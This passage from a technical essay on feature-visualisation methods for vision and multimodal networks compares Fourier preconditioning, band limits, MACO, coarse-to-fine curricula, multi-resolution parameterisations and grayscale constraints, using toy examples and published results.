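The weights don't move any of the peaks. At a peak in the interior of the search space, the gradient g is zero for every wave. The gradient with respect to z is w·g and no weight is zero, so both gradients are zero at the same images. Olah and colleagues make the same point and add that a change of coordinates can enlarge or shrink a peak's basin of attraction, the set of starting images from which the search reaches that peak.

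A variation on the earlier toy example shows how. Let a again be coarse shape and b fine texture, each between 0 and 1, but now let them interfere with each other:

f = a + 3b − 10ab

The activation f has two peaks, one with only shape (a = 1, b = 0, f = 1) and one with only texture (a = 0, b = 1, f = 3). Both searches start at a = b = 0. Plain gradient ascent increases b three times as fast as a. Once b passes 0.1, increasing a lowers the activation, so a shrinks back to 0 and the search ends at the texture peak.

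If preconditioning slows b by a factor of 100, the shape passes 0.3 while b is still about 0.005. Beyond that point texture lowers the activation, so b shrinks to 0 and the search ends with pure shape, which further steps don't change. In the earlier example, where shape and texture didn't interfere, the preconditioned search eventually reached the same textured image as the plain one.

Olah and colleagues left open which example better resembles a real network. They warned that pixels and Fourier coefficients are hard to compare fairly because each works best with different settings. A convincing test would run both searches from the same images until neither improved, then compare the spectra of the resulting images. If the weights only save time, the weighted images should slowly fill with texture too.

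*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) lists easier optimisation, altered basins and added constraints as separate reasons why changing the parameterisation can matter. It also gives an example from style transfer, in which a computer repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. Style transfer had rarely worked well with networks outside the VGG family. Optimising weighted Fourier coefficients instead of pixels gave attractive results with a different network, although the method also used random transformations. The paper suggests that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of newer networks may have been obstructing the search. This shows that the weights can have a large practical effect, but not whether they sped up the search or changed where it ended.

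Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, apply the weights to the gradient instead of the image. Their search adjusts the compressed version of a picture that a diffusion model works on. At each step they take the Fourier transform of the gradient, divide each wave by its frequency and transform back. With a plain gradient step, this would equal a parameterisation with w = 1/√k, because a parameterisation applies the weight twice. Like Olah and colleagues, they describe the aim as favouring smooth directions without moving the local maxima.

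They tuned their settings by eye on 30 channels and 30 features extracted by a second network. Filtering the gradient gave equal or better results in nearly every comparison. They started the search from a plausible picture made with the diffusion model itself, and without such a start it collapsed into high-frequency noise for every channel in the sweep. The filter evidently doesn't widen the basins of interpretable images enough for a random start to land in one. With a good start, 100 steps were enough, but that is too few to show where a much longer search would end.

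### Band limits and the sigmoid

A band limit sets w to zero for every wave above a chosen frequency. The update Δc = η·w²·g is then zero, so those waves never appear, regardless of their gradients or the number of steps.

Bladon and Bent use a band limit for their brain encoder. They define the coefficients on a 64×64 grid, surround them with zeros to fill a 256×256 grid, and apply the inverse Fourier transform. The resulting image contains waves of only up to about 32 cycles across each side. For each colour channel, the optimiser controls as many numbers as a 64×64 image has pixels, which is one sixteenth of the number in a 256×256 image.

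Bladon and Bent also penalise the sum of the squared coefficients to discourage fine texture. As they write it, this penalty treats all frequencies alike. Apart from a constant, it equals a penalty on the squared pixel values of the image before its final adjustment, so it mainly reduces contrast. It can also remove waves that contribute little activation for their size, which may include many fine waves. Bladon and Bent chose the smallest penalty strength that visibly suppressed the texture without affecting coarse structure.

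The final adjustment is a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which squeezes any number into the valid range for a pixel, between 0 and 1. A sigmoid bends the peaks and troughs of a wave, and a bent wave contains higher frequencies than the original. For small u,

σ(u) ≈ 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48

If u is a wave with k cycles, then u³ contains a wave with 3k cycles. Cubing a band-limited image that contains a 32-cycle wave therefore adds some detail at 96 cycles, well above the limit.

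The strength of the 96-cycle part depends on the contrast. If the wave swings between −1 and 1 before the sigmoid, the 96-cycle part is about 2% as strong as the 32-cycle part. If the wave swings between −4 and 4, it is about 17% as strong. With extreme contrast, the wave turns into hard black and white stripes and the ratio approaches one third. The penalty on squared coefficients keeps contrast down, so it also limits this leak into higher frequencies.

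Despite the leak, the optimiser can still adjust only the coarse coefficients, so it can't choose the strength and position of the 96-cycle wave independently of the wave that produced it. It can, however, raise the contrast of a coarse wave to sharpen its edges if the network responds to sharp edges. Filtering the image after the sigmoid would enforce the limit exactly, though some pixels might then fall slightly outside the valid range.

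### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

Fel and colleagues concluded that weighting the frequencies was not enough for large modern networks. The excess fine detail they measured in images from a vision transformer was absent in two older convolutional designs, LeNet and VGG. They suggest that favouring low frequencies stops working when a network is very deep, and high frequencies eventually enter the image. In their experience, adding more random transformations didn't help.

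Their alternative, magnitude constrained optimisation or MACO, writes each coefficient in terms of its magnitude r and phase φ:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))

As explained earlier, r stays at the wave's average over natural images and the search adjusts only φ, which halves the number of parameters:

φ* = the φ that maximises the average of f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))

Here τ is a random transformation of the image, and the average is taken over many of them. MACO uses two kinds of transformation, compared with ten in the version of the Fourier method that Fel and colleagues tested. It adds noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, then cuts out a random part of the image, on average 25% of its size, and enlarges that part. The search takes 256 steps.

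In 2009, Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall magnitude of the image. MACO fixes the magnitude of each wave separately, so the search can't strengthen fine waves by weakening coarse ones. It can still shift the waves to line them up. Where the peaks of many waves coincide, the image has a sharp spot or edge, whereas random phases give an even, cloudy texture.

The fixed magnitudes also act as weights. A small phase change Δφ moves a coefficient of magnitude r by r·Δφ, and the gradient with respect to φ contains another factor of r, so a plain gradient step would move the coefficient in proportion to r², just as the earlier method moves it in proportion to w². But Fel and colleagues used NAdam, a variant of Adam, so the factor of r in the gradient largely cancels. The phases of fine waves therefore change about as fast as those of coarse ones, even though MACO limits the strength of fine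 waves.

A fixed spectrum also has a drawback, because every picture must contain the same amount of fine detail as the average photograph, even if the unit responds most strongly to a smooth disc, which has less, or to dense stripes, which have more. A band limit would allow the disc but not the stripes.

### The evidence for MACO

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the weighted Fourier method and with a search over pixels. They made 500 images per method, each for a different ImageNet class, on two vision transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and a convolutional network (ResNetV2). They used the same ten transformations for the weighted Fourier method and the pixel search.

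The plausibility score measures how far an image's activations in the network's intermediate layers are from those of photographs of its class. The FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the whole set of images with a set of photographs, using the features of a separate network. Lower scores are better for both. For transferability, the table shows how often six other classifiers recognised the intended class, on average.

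| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Transferability (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

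Comparing the Fourier method with pixels gives the most direct evidence on weighting, because both used the same transformations. The Fourier method improved plausibility by only 3% to 5%, and its FID on FlexiViT was slightly worse. So on these large networks, weighted coefficients helped little when the search already used strong random transformations.

MACO improved plausibility by 19% to 40% over the Fourier method. However, it takes its magnitudes from photographs, and images that resemble photographs get higher plausibility scores, so some of the improvement follows from its design. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic image needn't explain the network better, and that an informative image may need a different spectrum from that of natural images.

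Transferability is stronger evidence, because a pattern that exploits one network's quirks shouldn't fool six others. MACO's images transferred better in all 18 comparisons. The smallest gap was for images made from ViT and shown to MobileNet (48% against 37%), and the largest was for images made from ResNetV2 and shown to VGG16 (90% against 20%). But a classifier may recognise an object more easily when the picture has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as its training photographs. That would help MACO's images transfer even if they revealed no more about the original network.

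The researchers also tested whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. They recruited 191 participants and excluded 17 who performed significantly below chance, leaving 174. Participants saw pairs of copies of a photograph, each copy with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate a unit more strongly. There were 57 pairs, covering 19 classes on each of three networks. Depending on their group, participants also saw MACO images with a mask that fades out unimportant areas, MACO images without the mask, images from the Fourier method, or no visualisations.

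The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with unmasked MACO images as with no images, and twice as high with masked ones. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right about 79% of the time with unmasked MACO images. MACO also beat the Fourier method significantly, with and without the mask.

People's accuracy with the Fourier images didn't differ significantly from their accuracy with no images. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that the method fails to help people understand deeper networks, which goes too far. Their estimates imply that the Fourier images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, which would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to 66%. The study wasn't precise enough to distinguish this from no effect.

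All the units in the study were output classes such as "broccoli" and "hot dog", so participants could often guess what mattered. In a pilot where the less damaging cover usually fell on the background, people without images were right 83% of the time. The researchers made the main task harder by placing the less damaging cover on another object or another part of the same object. The result may not extend to hidden units, which have no class for people to guess from.

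### How much does the fixed spectrum contribute?

MACO differs from the Fourier method in both its transformations and its fixed magnitudes. Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT, and also tried the Fourier method with and without transformations. The search maximises the logit, which is the raw class score.

| Version | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Logit |
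|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without cropping | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The plausibility scores here are much lower than in the main comparison, where MACO scored 1,473 on the same network, so only scores within the same table can be meaningfully compared.

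Removing cropping and noise from MACO more than doubles its logit, from 5.05 to 11.7, and makes the images less plausible. Fel and colleagues see an inherent trade-off between logit and plausibility. There seems to be one within a single method, but it doesn't hold between methods. Full MACO has a higher logit than the Fourier method with transformations (5.12 against 3.22) and a better plausibility score (571.7 against 673.3, where lower is better). Changing the restrictions can therefore improve the images without lowering the activation.

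Comparing MACO and the Fourier method without transformations comes closest to isolating the effect of fixing the magnitudes. MACO's logit is 6% lower, its plausibility is 4% better, and its FID is 4% worse, so fixing the magnitudes alone makes little difference to these scores. Most of MACO's advantage appears only when it is combined with cropping and noise, and the Fourier method used a different set of transformations. Running the Fourier method with MACO's cropping and noise would show whether the fixed magnitudes are necessary for that advantage.

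Cropping may itself limit fine detail. The images were 512 pixels wide, so a crop a quarter of that width has 128 pixels and can hold at most 64 cycles. Enlarging it to 224 pixels, a common input size, doesn't add finer waves, although an image of that size could hold 112 cycles. With crops this size, the network never receives the finest detail that its input allows, and the search gets no reward for creating it.

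The mask also accounts for about a third of the difference in plausibility between full MACO and its most basic version, though Fel and colleagues say it doesn't significantly affect any of the scores. Even without the mask, MACO scores better than the Fourier method with transformations on all three measures.

### Later uses of MACO

*VITAL* (2025) found MACO's images easier to read at 1,024 pixels than at 224 when preparing them for comparison with its own method. A larger grid can hold finer waves, and MACO gives each wave only the strength it has in photographs. Fine detail therefore doesn't have to make an image harder to read, as long as the optimiser can't make it too strong.

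Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use MACO to help describe a classifier's reasons in words. For each photograph they find the six neurons that contributed most to the predicted class, then make an image that maximises the sum of those neurons' activations. They tested on 1,000 photographs whether the classifier assigned each new image to the class it had predicted for the original photograph.

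With ResNet-50 it did so for 92% of the images, but with a vision transformer for only 11%. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the classifier's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Applying MACO to these features instead of the original neurons raised the figure to 99% for the transformer but lowered it to 83% for ResNet-50.

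Both sets of images had MACO's fixed spectrum, so the failure with the original transformer neurons wasn't due to excess high-frequency energy. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute it to transformers mixing several concepts in each neuron. Limiting the spectrum can't fix this, because an image can strongly activate six such neurons without containing the combination of concepts that made the classifier choose the class.

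Yamauchi and colleagues also note that MACO tends to repeat the same pattern across an image. Fixing the magnitudes does not prevent this, because the phases determine where things appear. They worked around the problem by averaging their results over six random crops of each image.

### Is phase what matters to a network?

Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes with experiments on people. In 1981, Oppenheim and Lim combined the phases of one image with the magnitudes of another, and the result looked like the first image. But Guyader and colleagues, whose 2004 study Fel and colleagues cite, describe rapid scene categorisation in their title as "an amplitude-based process" (amplitude is another word for magnitude). A network might also use phase and magnitude differently from the way people do.

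Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, repeated the swap inside four classifiers, using 2,488 pairs of images from different classes. At a chosen layer, Yıldırım combined the magnitudes of one image's activations with the phases of the other's, then ran the rest of the network. Most activations are real numbers, and the phase of a real number is its sign.

By the last block of layers, the prediction followed the image that supplied the phases or signs in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the network. In three of the four networks, replacing each image's internal magnitudes with an average barely reduced accuracy. In the fourth, ResNet-50, accuracy fell almost to chance. Its layers set negative activations to zero, so afterwards every sign is the same and only the magnitudes carry information.

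MACO, however, fixes the magnitudes of waves in the image. When Yıldırım swapped the phases of the images themselves, the prediction followed the phases only about 14% of the time in the two networks trained for the study. The networks construct the phase code in their later layers, so its existence doesn't justify fixing magnitudes in the image.

The 14% figure isn't a direct test of MACO either. A swap gives an image the magnitudes of another particular photograph, which may push the prediction towards the wrong class, while MACO uses an average over many photographs. MACO also optimises the phases to suit its fixed magnitudes. The result does show that replacing a photograph's magnitudes often changes the prediction, even when its phases are kept.

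*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) finds that simple networks first learn to distinguish classes by amplitude and only later by phase. If a larger network keeps some of what it learned early, a unit might respond partly to how much fine detail an image contains, since this helps distinguish gravel from sky, for example. MACO could rearrange that detail but not increase it, so its images would not show this part of the unit's response.

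## Why start at low resolution, and how do the schedules differ?

Researchers start at low resolution so that the overall layout of an image can settle before the optimiser can add fine detail. They hope that later steps will then refine the layout instead of covering it with texture.

There are three main schedules. A low-resolution-first curriculum optimises a small image, enlarges it and repeats until the image reaches full resolution. A second schedule keeps the image at low resolution throughout. A third, called a multi-resolution parameterisation, builds the image as a sum of components at many resolutions and optimises them all at once. The second schedule is the only one in which the optimiser can never add fine texture.

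### DeepDream's octaves

The low-resolution-first curriculum goes back to DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced in *Inceptionism* (2015). DeepDream usually starts from a photograph rather than noise, and it raises the overall activity of a whole layer rather than of one unit. Google released the code as a notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which works at four sizes, called octaves:

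1. Shrink the photograph three times, by a factor of 1.4 each time. A photograph 1,024 pixels wide gives versions about 731, 522 and 373 pixels wide.
2. Take ten steps of gradient ascent on the smallest version.
3. Subtract the smallest photograph from the result, which leaves only the detail that the search has added.
4. Enlarge this detail, add it to the next photograph up, and take ten more steps.
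5. Repeat until the image is back to full size.

TensorFlow's later *DeepDream* tutorial explains that searching at a single size gives a noisy image whose patterns all seem to have the same scale. To avoid this, it uses five sizes, or octaves, each 1.3 times as large as the last, and takes 50 steps at each. A dog's face that appears 100 pixels wide at the smallest size ends up about 275 pixels wide, and the later octaves can fill it with smaller patterns.

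Even at the smallest octave, the optimiser can alternate light and dark from one pixel to the next, because the notebook resizes the network's input to match each version of the photograph. It can therefore produce patterns that exploit the network's strides from the first step. These patterns don't survive enlargement as well as broad shapes, which stay almost unchanged. Enlarging a two-pixel pattern by a factor of 1.4 makes it repeat every 2.8 pixels, which no longer lines up with a stride of 2, and the interpolation also blurs it.

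The last octave can still add new texture at full resolution, but it runs for only ten steps. The notebook scales each step to change pixels by 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 on average, so ten steps change them by at most 15 levels on average.

### Curricula that start from noise

*Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to class images. To make an image 224 pixels wide, it starts with a patch of random noise 28 pixels wide. The first stage enlarges the patch to 42 pixels, surrounds it with a 7-pixel border of fresh noise to make 56, and takes 400 steps. Six more stages each enlarge the image by 14 pixels, add another 7-pixel border and take 400 steps. At every step the method also shifts the image and randomly changes the brightness and contrast of each colour channel.

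They start at low resolution more for the sake of layout than texture. They expected a restricted search to place recognisable features better, and they show an image in which a search that began at full size split a jay across the edges. That image came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Engstrom and colleagues found that such networks give fairly clean images without any constraint, so the example provides little evidence about whether a coarse start prevents adversarial texture.

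Ghiasi and colleagues also made one image per class from two ordinary networks and had a range of other networks classify them. They compared their method with a version of DeepDream that uses smoothness and magnitude penalties.

| Network that produced the images | Plug-In Inversion | DeepDream with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32, a vision transformer | 77.0% | 35.2% |
| ResMLP 36, built from fully connected layers | 49.2% | 51.3% |

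The figures are the average share of images that the networks assigned to the intended class. The gain on the transformer is large, but the methods differ in several ways, including the random colour changes. The baseline may also have started at low resolution. It is a simplified form of DeepInversion, a 2020 method by Yin and colleagues. Ghiasi and colleagues note that DeepInversion used a similar enlargement as a warm-up.

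In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) use a simpler schedule to make images that match a caption according to CLIP. They start at 64 pixels, move to 128 at step 900 and to 224 at step 1,800, and stop at step 3,400. Bladon and Bent go from 64 to 128 to 256 pixels for their brain encoder.

| Curriculum | Image widths in pixels | Steps at each width |
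|---|---|---|
| *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* | 373, 522, 731, 1,024 | 10 |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | 56 to 224, in seven stages | 400 |
| Kazemi and colleagues | 64, 128, 224 | 900, 900, 1,600 |
| Bladon and Bent | 64, 128, 256 | Not stated |

Bladon and Bent suggest that a curriculum might prevent adversarial texture because the optimiser settles on a global structure before it has any fine detail to exploit. They report that the curriculum raised the selectivity ratio of the face area from 3.59 to 13.33.

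### Does the coarse start affect where the search ends?

Since a curriculum no longer forbids anything in its last stage, any lasting benefit has to come from the route the search took.

A toy example shows that the path taken during optimisation can have little effect on the result. Let a be the strength of a coarse shape, b the strength of a fine texture, and f = a + 2b the activation. The constraint a² + b² ≤ 1 limits the contrast.

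If the search stays coarse, b is 0 and the best it can do is a = 1, which gives f = 1. Now suppose it starts coarse, reaches a = 1 and then frees b. The activation rises with b, and the limit on contrast means that b can only grow if a shrinks. The search slides around the circle, exchanging shape for texture. With a step size of 0.01, and with each step scaled back onto the circle, it goes as follows:

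| Steps after freeing b | a | b | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 200 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 2.24 |

It ends at a = 1/√5 and b = 2/√5, where f = √5, or about 2.24. A search that adjusts both numbers from the start ends at the same point. The image looks coarse after 20 steps only because the search hasn't finished.

When a function has more than one peak, the early steps of a search can determine which peak it reaches. The earlier function f = a + 3b − 10ab has a shape peak (f = 1) and a texture peak (f = 3). Suppose the search begins at a = b = 0, again with steps of 0.01, but holds b at 0 for a while.

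| Coarse steps before freeing b | a when b becomes free | Where the search ends | Final f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Texture | 3 |
| 15 | 0.15 | Texture | 3 |
| 25 | 0.25 | Shape | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | Shape | 1 |

The boundary is at a = 0.2. Until one of the two numbers reaches the edge of its range, a − b − 0.2 grows by 10% at every step, so it keeps the sign it has when b becomes free. Fifteen coarse steps make no difference to the final result, and 25 work as well as 100.

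In this example, the curriculum works by leading the search to the lower of the two peaks. A drop in activation therefore doesn't show that a curriculum has failed, and a cleaner image may require one. If the fully converged image is just as textured as it was without the curriculum, the search probably hasn't reached a different peak.

A curriculum that ends at full resolution can thus help only if the activation has several peaks or if the search stops early. DeepDream takes only ten steps in its last stage, which suggests that stopping early matters there. Early stopping is a less likely explanation for Kazemi and colleagues' images, because their last stage takes 1,600 steps with Adam at a step size of 0.1, enough to cross the whole brightness range many times. The coarse start may not be what limits texture in their images either, because they also use random transformations and a smoothness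 penalty, and they report no run that begins at full resolution.

### Staying at low resolution

The simplest way to stop texture from coming back is never to add the finer waves. For their main results, Bladon and Bent keep the 64×64 grid of Fourier coefficients for all 3,000 steps. They repeat the search from five random starts for each brain region.

This limits the detail the network receives, which DeepDream's small octaves don't do. The finest wave the optimiser controls repeats every 8 pixels, so the optimiser can't make neighbouring pixels alternate at any stage.

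Bladon and Bent also tried the three-stage curriculum with grayscale images and found it "not obviously better" than staying at 64×64. This favours the simpler schedule for their encoder, though they give no figures for the comparison. The first toy example suggests a possible explanation. If the later stages mostly add texture, they raise the activation without improving the picture, so a researcher loses little by leaving them out.

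Keeping the resolution low hides any preference a unit has for detail finer than the grid allows, however long the search runs. With a curriculum, such a preference can still appear in the last stage, when the resolution is highest.

### Optimising every resolution at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, avoid stages altogether. Like Fort and Lakshminarayanan's changes to photographs, their images are sums of components at many resolutions. They write an image 224 pixels wide as

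I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize₂₂₄(P_r) )

Here P_r is a colour image r pixels wide, with r running from 1 to 224. The method enlarges every P_r to full size and adds the results. The tanh function maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1, which is then rescaled to give pixel values between 0 and 1.

If r takes every whole value, the optimiser adjusts about 11.3 million numbers to make an image that has only about 150,000, so many combinations of components give the same image. The method doesn't rule out any image, because P₂₂₄ alone can produce all of them.

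Fort and Whitaker use it to make CLIP's description of an image match its description of a text prompt. Each step works as follows:

1. Build an image 336 pixels wide from the components.
2. Make 32 copies, each with a random shift of up to 56 pixels in each direction and with random noise of standard deviation 0.2.
3. Crop each copy to 224 pixels and measure how well it matches the prompt according to three CLIP models.
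4. Average the gradients and update all the components together.

The search takes only 100 steps of plain gradient ascent, with a step size of 0.2. One CLIP model is enough, although some models were much worse than others for no obvious reason.

The evidence that the components matter is a set of three pictures. Optimising pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding the random shifts, the noise and the three models gave some structure but not a coherent picture. Adding the components at many resolutions produced a natural-looking image. Fort and Whitaker say the components aren't sufficient without the shifts and noise, much as Fourier weights and random shifts work together in *Feature Visualization*. They give no scores for the three versions, and we can't judge how often each version succeeds from pictures chosen for a figure.

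### Why this favours coarse structure

Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method works so well. Counting how many components can move each wave explains part of it. The calculation below is not theirs and is only a rough approximation. It assumes plain gradient ascent with the same step size for every component, ignores the tanh, and treats enlargement as copying each small pixel into a square block.

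A pixel of P_r then controls a block 224/r pixels wide, which contains (224/r)² pixels of the final image. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of all those pixels. Updating it changes the whole block by that sum, which is the block's average gradient multiplied by (224/r)².

Averaging over blocks wipes out waves that are too fine for the blocks and roughly preserves the rest. A component r pixels wide can hold waves of up to r/2 cycles, so a wave with f cycles receives a push from every component with r of at least 2f. Adding up the pushes gives

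Σ (224/r)², for r from 2f to 224 ≈ 224² × (1/(2f) − 1/224)

where the right-hand side replaces the sum with an integral. If the activation is equally sensitive to every wave, the step at frequency f is therefore roughly proportional to 1/(2f) − 1/224.

| Cycles per image width | Step, relative to a wave of 1 cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | about 1/9 |
| 32 | about 1/44 |
| 100 | about 1/925 |

The formula gives zero at 112 cycles, the finest detail the grid can hold. But the full-resolution component still moves these waves as fast as an ordinary search over pixels would, so they are slow only relative to coarser waves.

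On this estimate, less than a tenth of the squared size of each step goes into waves with more than 32 cycles, compared with about 92% in an ordinary search over pixels. The multi-resolution parameterisation is therefore a kind of preconditioning, and its effect is close to that of dividing the gradient by frequency. Like other preconditioning, it does not move the objective's peaks.

It can still change which peak the search reaches. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives an example with two numbers, x and y. Each has the error (z² − 1)², where z is the number's value, so 1 and −1 are equally good. The example is about animation frames, which line up better when they share a low-resolution component, but x and y could also be neighbouring pixels. If they start at 0.5 and −0.1 and gradient descent adjusts them separately, x goes to 1 and y goes to −1, which is the beginning of a checkerboard.

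Suppose we now add a shared number s, so that the pixels are x = s + p and y = s + q, and adjust all three numbers. At the start, the pull on x towards 1 is nearly four times as strong as the pull on y towards −1. Because both pixels include s, the stronger pull also moves y past zero, and both pixels end at 1. The checkerboard is still an equally good solution that the search can express, but its basin of attraction is now smaller.

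### Does a natural spectrum mean a natural image?

Fort and Whitaker report that the power spectrum of a generated image falls as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, as it does in photographs. They take this as a sign that the method guides the search towards images that make sense to people. Power is the square of a wave's magnitude, so the magnitudes fall as 1/f.

The approximation above suggests a less interesting explanation, that the method would tend towards a photograph-like spectrum whatever the network had learned. For coarse waves, 1/(2f) is much larger than 1/224, so the step size is nearly proportional to 1/f. If the gradient were equally strong at every frequency, the image's power would then fall as 1/f². Real gradients are less even, and at high frequencies the formula falls faster than 1/f, but the tendency would remain.

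A 1/f² spectrum also doesn't determine an image's phases, so it doesn't guarantee recognisable content. The recognisable volcanoes and city streets in Fort and Whitaker's figures are better evidence than the spectrum, because the parameterisation contains no information about volcanoes.

### A test on Gemma 3

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that accepts both text and images. The paper examines how early in the network a word such as "Jupiter" and a picture of Jupiter produce similar activations.

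For each concept, they recorded the activations its word produced at a chosen layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then optimised an image so that its activations at that layer pointed in the same direction as this difference. The image was 448 pixels wide and had 23 components, at widths of 8, 28, 48 and so on up to 448. Each optimisation took 600 steps, with random shifts and noise.

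They did this for more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. To judge the results, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times per image what it showed, in one word. In an easier version of the test, the question named the category, such as "animal". These are the approximate recognition rates for images made from layer 1:

| Category | With the category named | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | over 50% | 45% |
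| Seasons | 70% | near 0% |
| Activities | 50% | 15% |
| Celebrations | 30% | near 0% |

GPT-5 played no part in the optimisation, so a pattern that exploited only a quirk of Gemma shouldn't have led GPT-5 to the right answer. The animal results are the most convincing, since naming the category hardly mattered and there are many animals to choose from. The result for seasons is much weaker, because there were only four images per layer and a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time.

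Recognition fell to nearly zero for almost every category at layers 15 and 20. Wybitul and colleagues found a likely reason in a separate test with photographs of apples and oranges. In roughly those layers, Gemma's activations for the words "apple" and "orange" were more similar to its activations for white noise than to those for photographs of either fruit. If noise scores higher than a photograph, a search that finds noise is optimising the objective correctly, and slowing the fine waves can't fix the objective. InternVL 3 8B, which they tested on animals, showed no such collapse.

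Many of the images also contained writing that named or described the concept instead of a picture of it. Fort and Whitaker had the same problem with CLIP and countered it by penalising similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". A preference for coarse structure doesn't remove letters, because their strokes are broad enough to count as coarse. The writing is arguably a genuine finding here, since it suggests that Gemma links written words in images to their meanings from the first layer.

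Wybitul and colleagues did not compare the method with a plain search over pixels, so the recognition rates don't show how much the components contributed. They warn that the constraints may sometimes be too strict and could hide real alignment between words and images when it takes a form the method doesn't favour. They therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. Famous people, for example, were almost never recognisable at any layer. Gemma may not connect the names to faces in those layers, or it may do so through details that this kind of search is slow to produce.

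## What does removing colour take away from the optimiser?

Removing colour leaves the optimiser with one brightness value per pixel instead of separate values for red, green and blue. The optimiser can no longer make coloured patterns, but it can still make black-and-white patterns as fine as the pixel grid allows.

### Red, green and blue rise together

A pixel with a high red value in a photograph usually has a high green value too, because both rise with the amount of light. Wronski (2020) shows this in *dimensionality reduction for image and texture set compression* by plotting red against green for every pixel of an image. When Wronski instead described each pixel by its brightness and by red minus green, the correlation disappeared, and red minus green varied much less than the original values. Eyes reduce the same redundancy by comparing signals from different light-sensitive cells,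 according to *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* (2024).

To remove the correlation in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues measured it in the network's training images. The result is a covariance matrix Σ, a 3×3 table of how much each colour varies and how strongly each pair varies together. They then computed a matrix A that satisfies

A·Aᵀ = Σ

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The optimiser adjusts three uncorrelated numbers z, and A·z gives the red, green and blue values.

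Many matrices satisfy this equation. The article describes a triangular one, but the published code contains one that isn't triangular, which puzzled a user in the forum thread *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset* (2020). With plain gradient ascent the choice makes no difference. If g is the gradient with respect to red, green and blue, the colour changes by

A·Δz = η·A·Aᵀ·g = η·Σ·g

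which depends only on Σ. With Adam the choice can matter, because Adam rescales each number in z separately.

Suppose each colour has a variance of 1 and every pair of colours has a correlation of 0.9. The table shows the steps for two gradients, leaving out the factor η.

| Gradient (red, green, blue) | Step in ordinary colours | Step in decorrelated colours |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter: (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2.8, 2.8, 2.8) |
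| More red, less green: (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |

Decorrelation makes the colour change 28 times slower relative to the brightness change. This is preconditioning, so every colour stays available.

### What grayscale forbids

Grayscale is a hard constraint. It allows only colours on the line R = G = B, so a 256×256 image has 65,536 free values instead of 196,608. If y is the shared value at a pixel, the chain rule gives

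∂f/∂y = ∂f/∂R + ∂f/∂G + ∂f/∂B

Bladon and Bent remove colour by averaging the three decorrelated channels and skipping the colour matrix, which could otherwise turn equal channel values into a tint. On their 64×64 grid, the optimiser effectively controls 4,096 numbers instead of 12,288.

Nothing in this constraint relates a pixel to its neighbours, so it doesn't limit spatial frequency. Even the finest black and white stripes are already grey. A band limit and grayscale therefore exclude different things:

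| Pattern | With a band limit of 32 cycles | In grayscale |
|---|---|---|
| Broad light and dark areas | Allowed | Allowed |
| Broad red and green areas | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Black and white stripes, 100 cycles | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Red and green stripes, 100 cycles | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A fine pattern in the gradient survives in grayscale only if its colour channels don't cancel out. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is 1 for red and −1 for green, and the signs are reversed at the next pixel. In grayscale, the red and green gradients cancel at both pixels, so they don't push the optimiser towards a grey texture there. If red and green have the same sign at each pixel, their gradients add up and a black-and-white texture grows.

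Bladon and Bent's colour image for the brain's face area showed a face with a pink and teal tint and a fine, textured overlay. The grayscale image had neither, although the two activations were almost equal (0.343 and 0.339). Bladon and Bent attribute the overlay to the extra freedom of having three times as many parameters. But both searches used the same 64×64 grid, so the grayscale search could have made an equally fine overlay. That it didn't suggests that the encoder's response to this texture depended largely on colour differences.

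### Is adversarial texture mostly colour or brightness?

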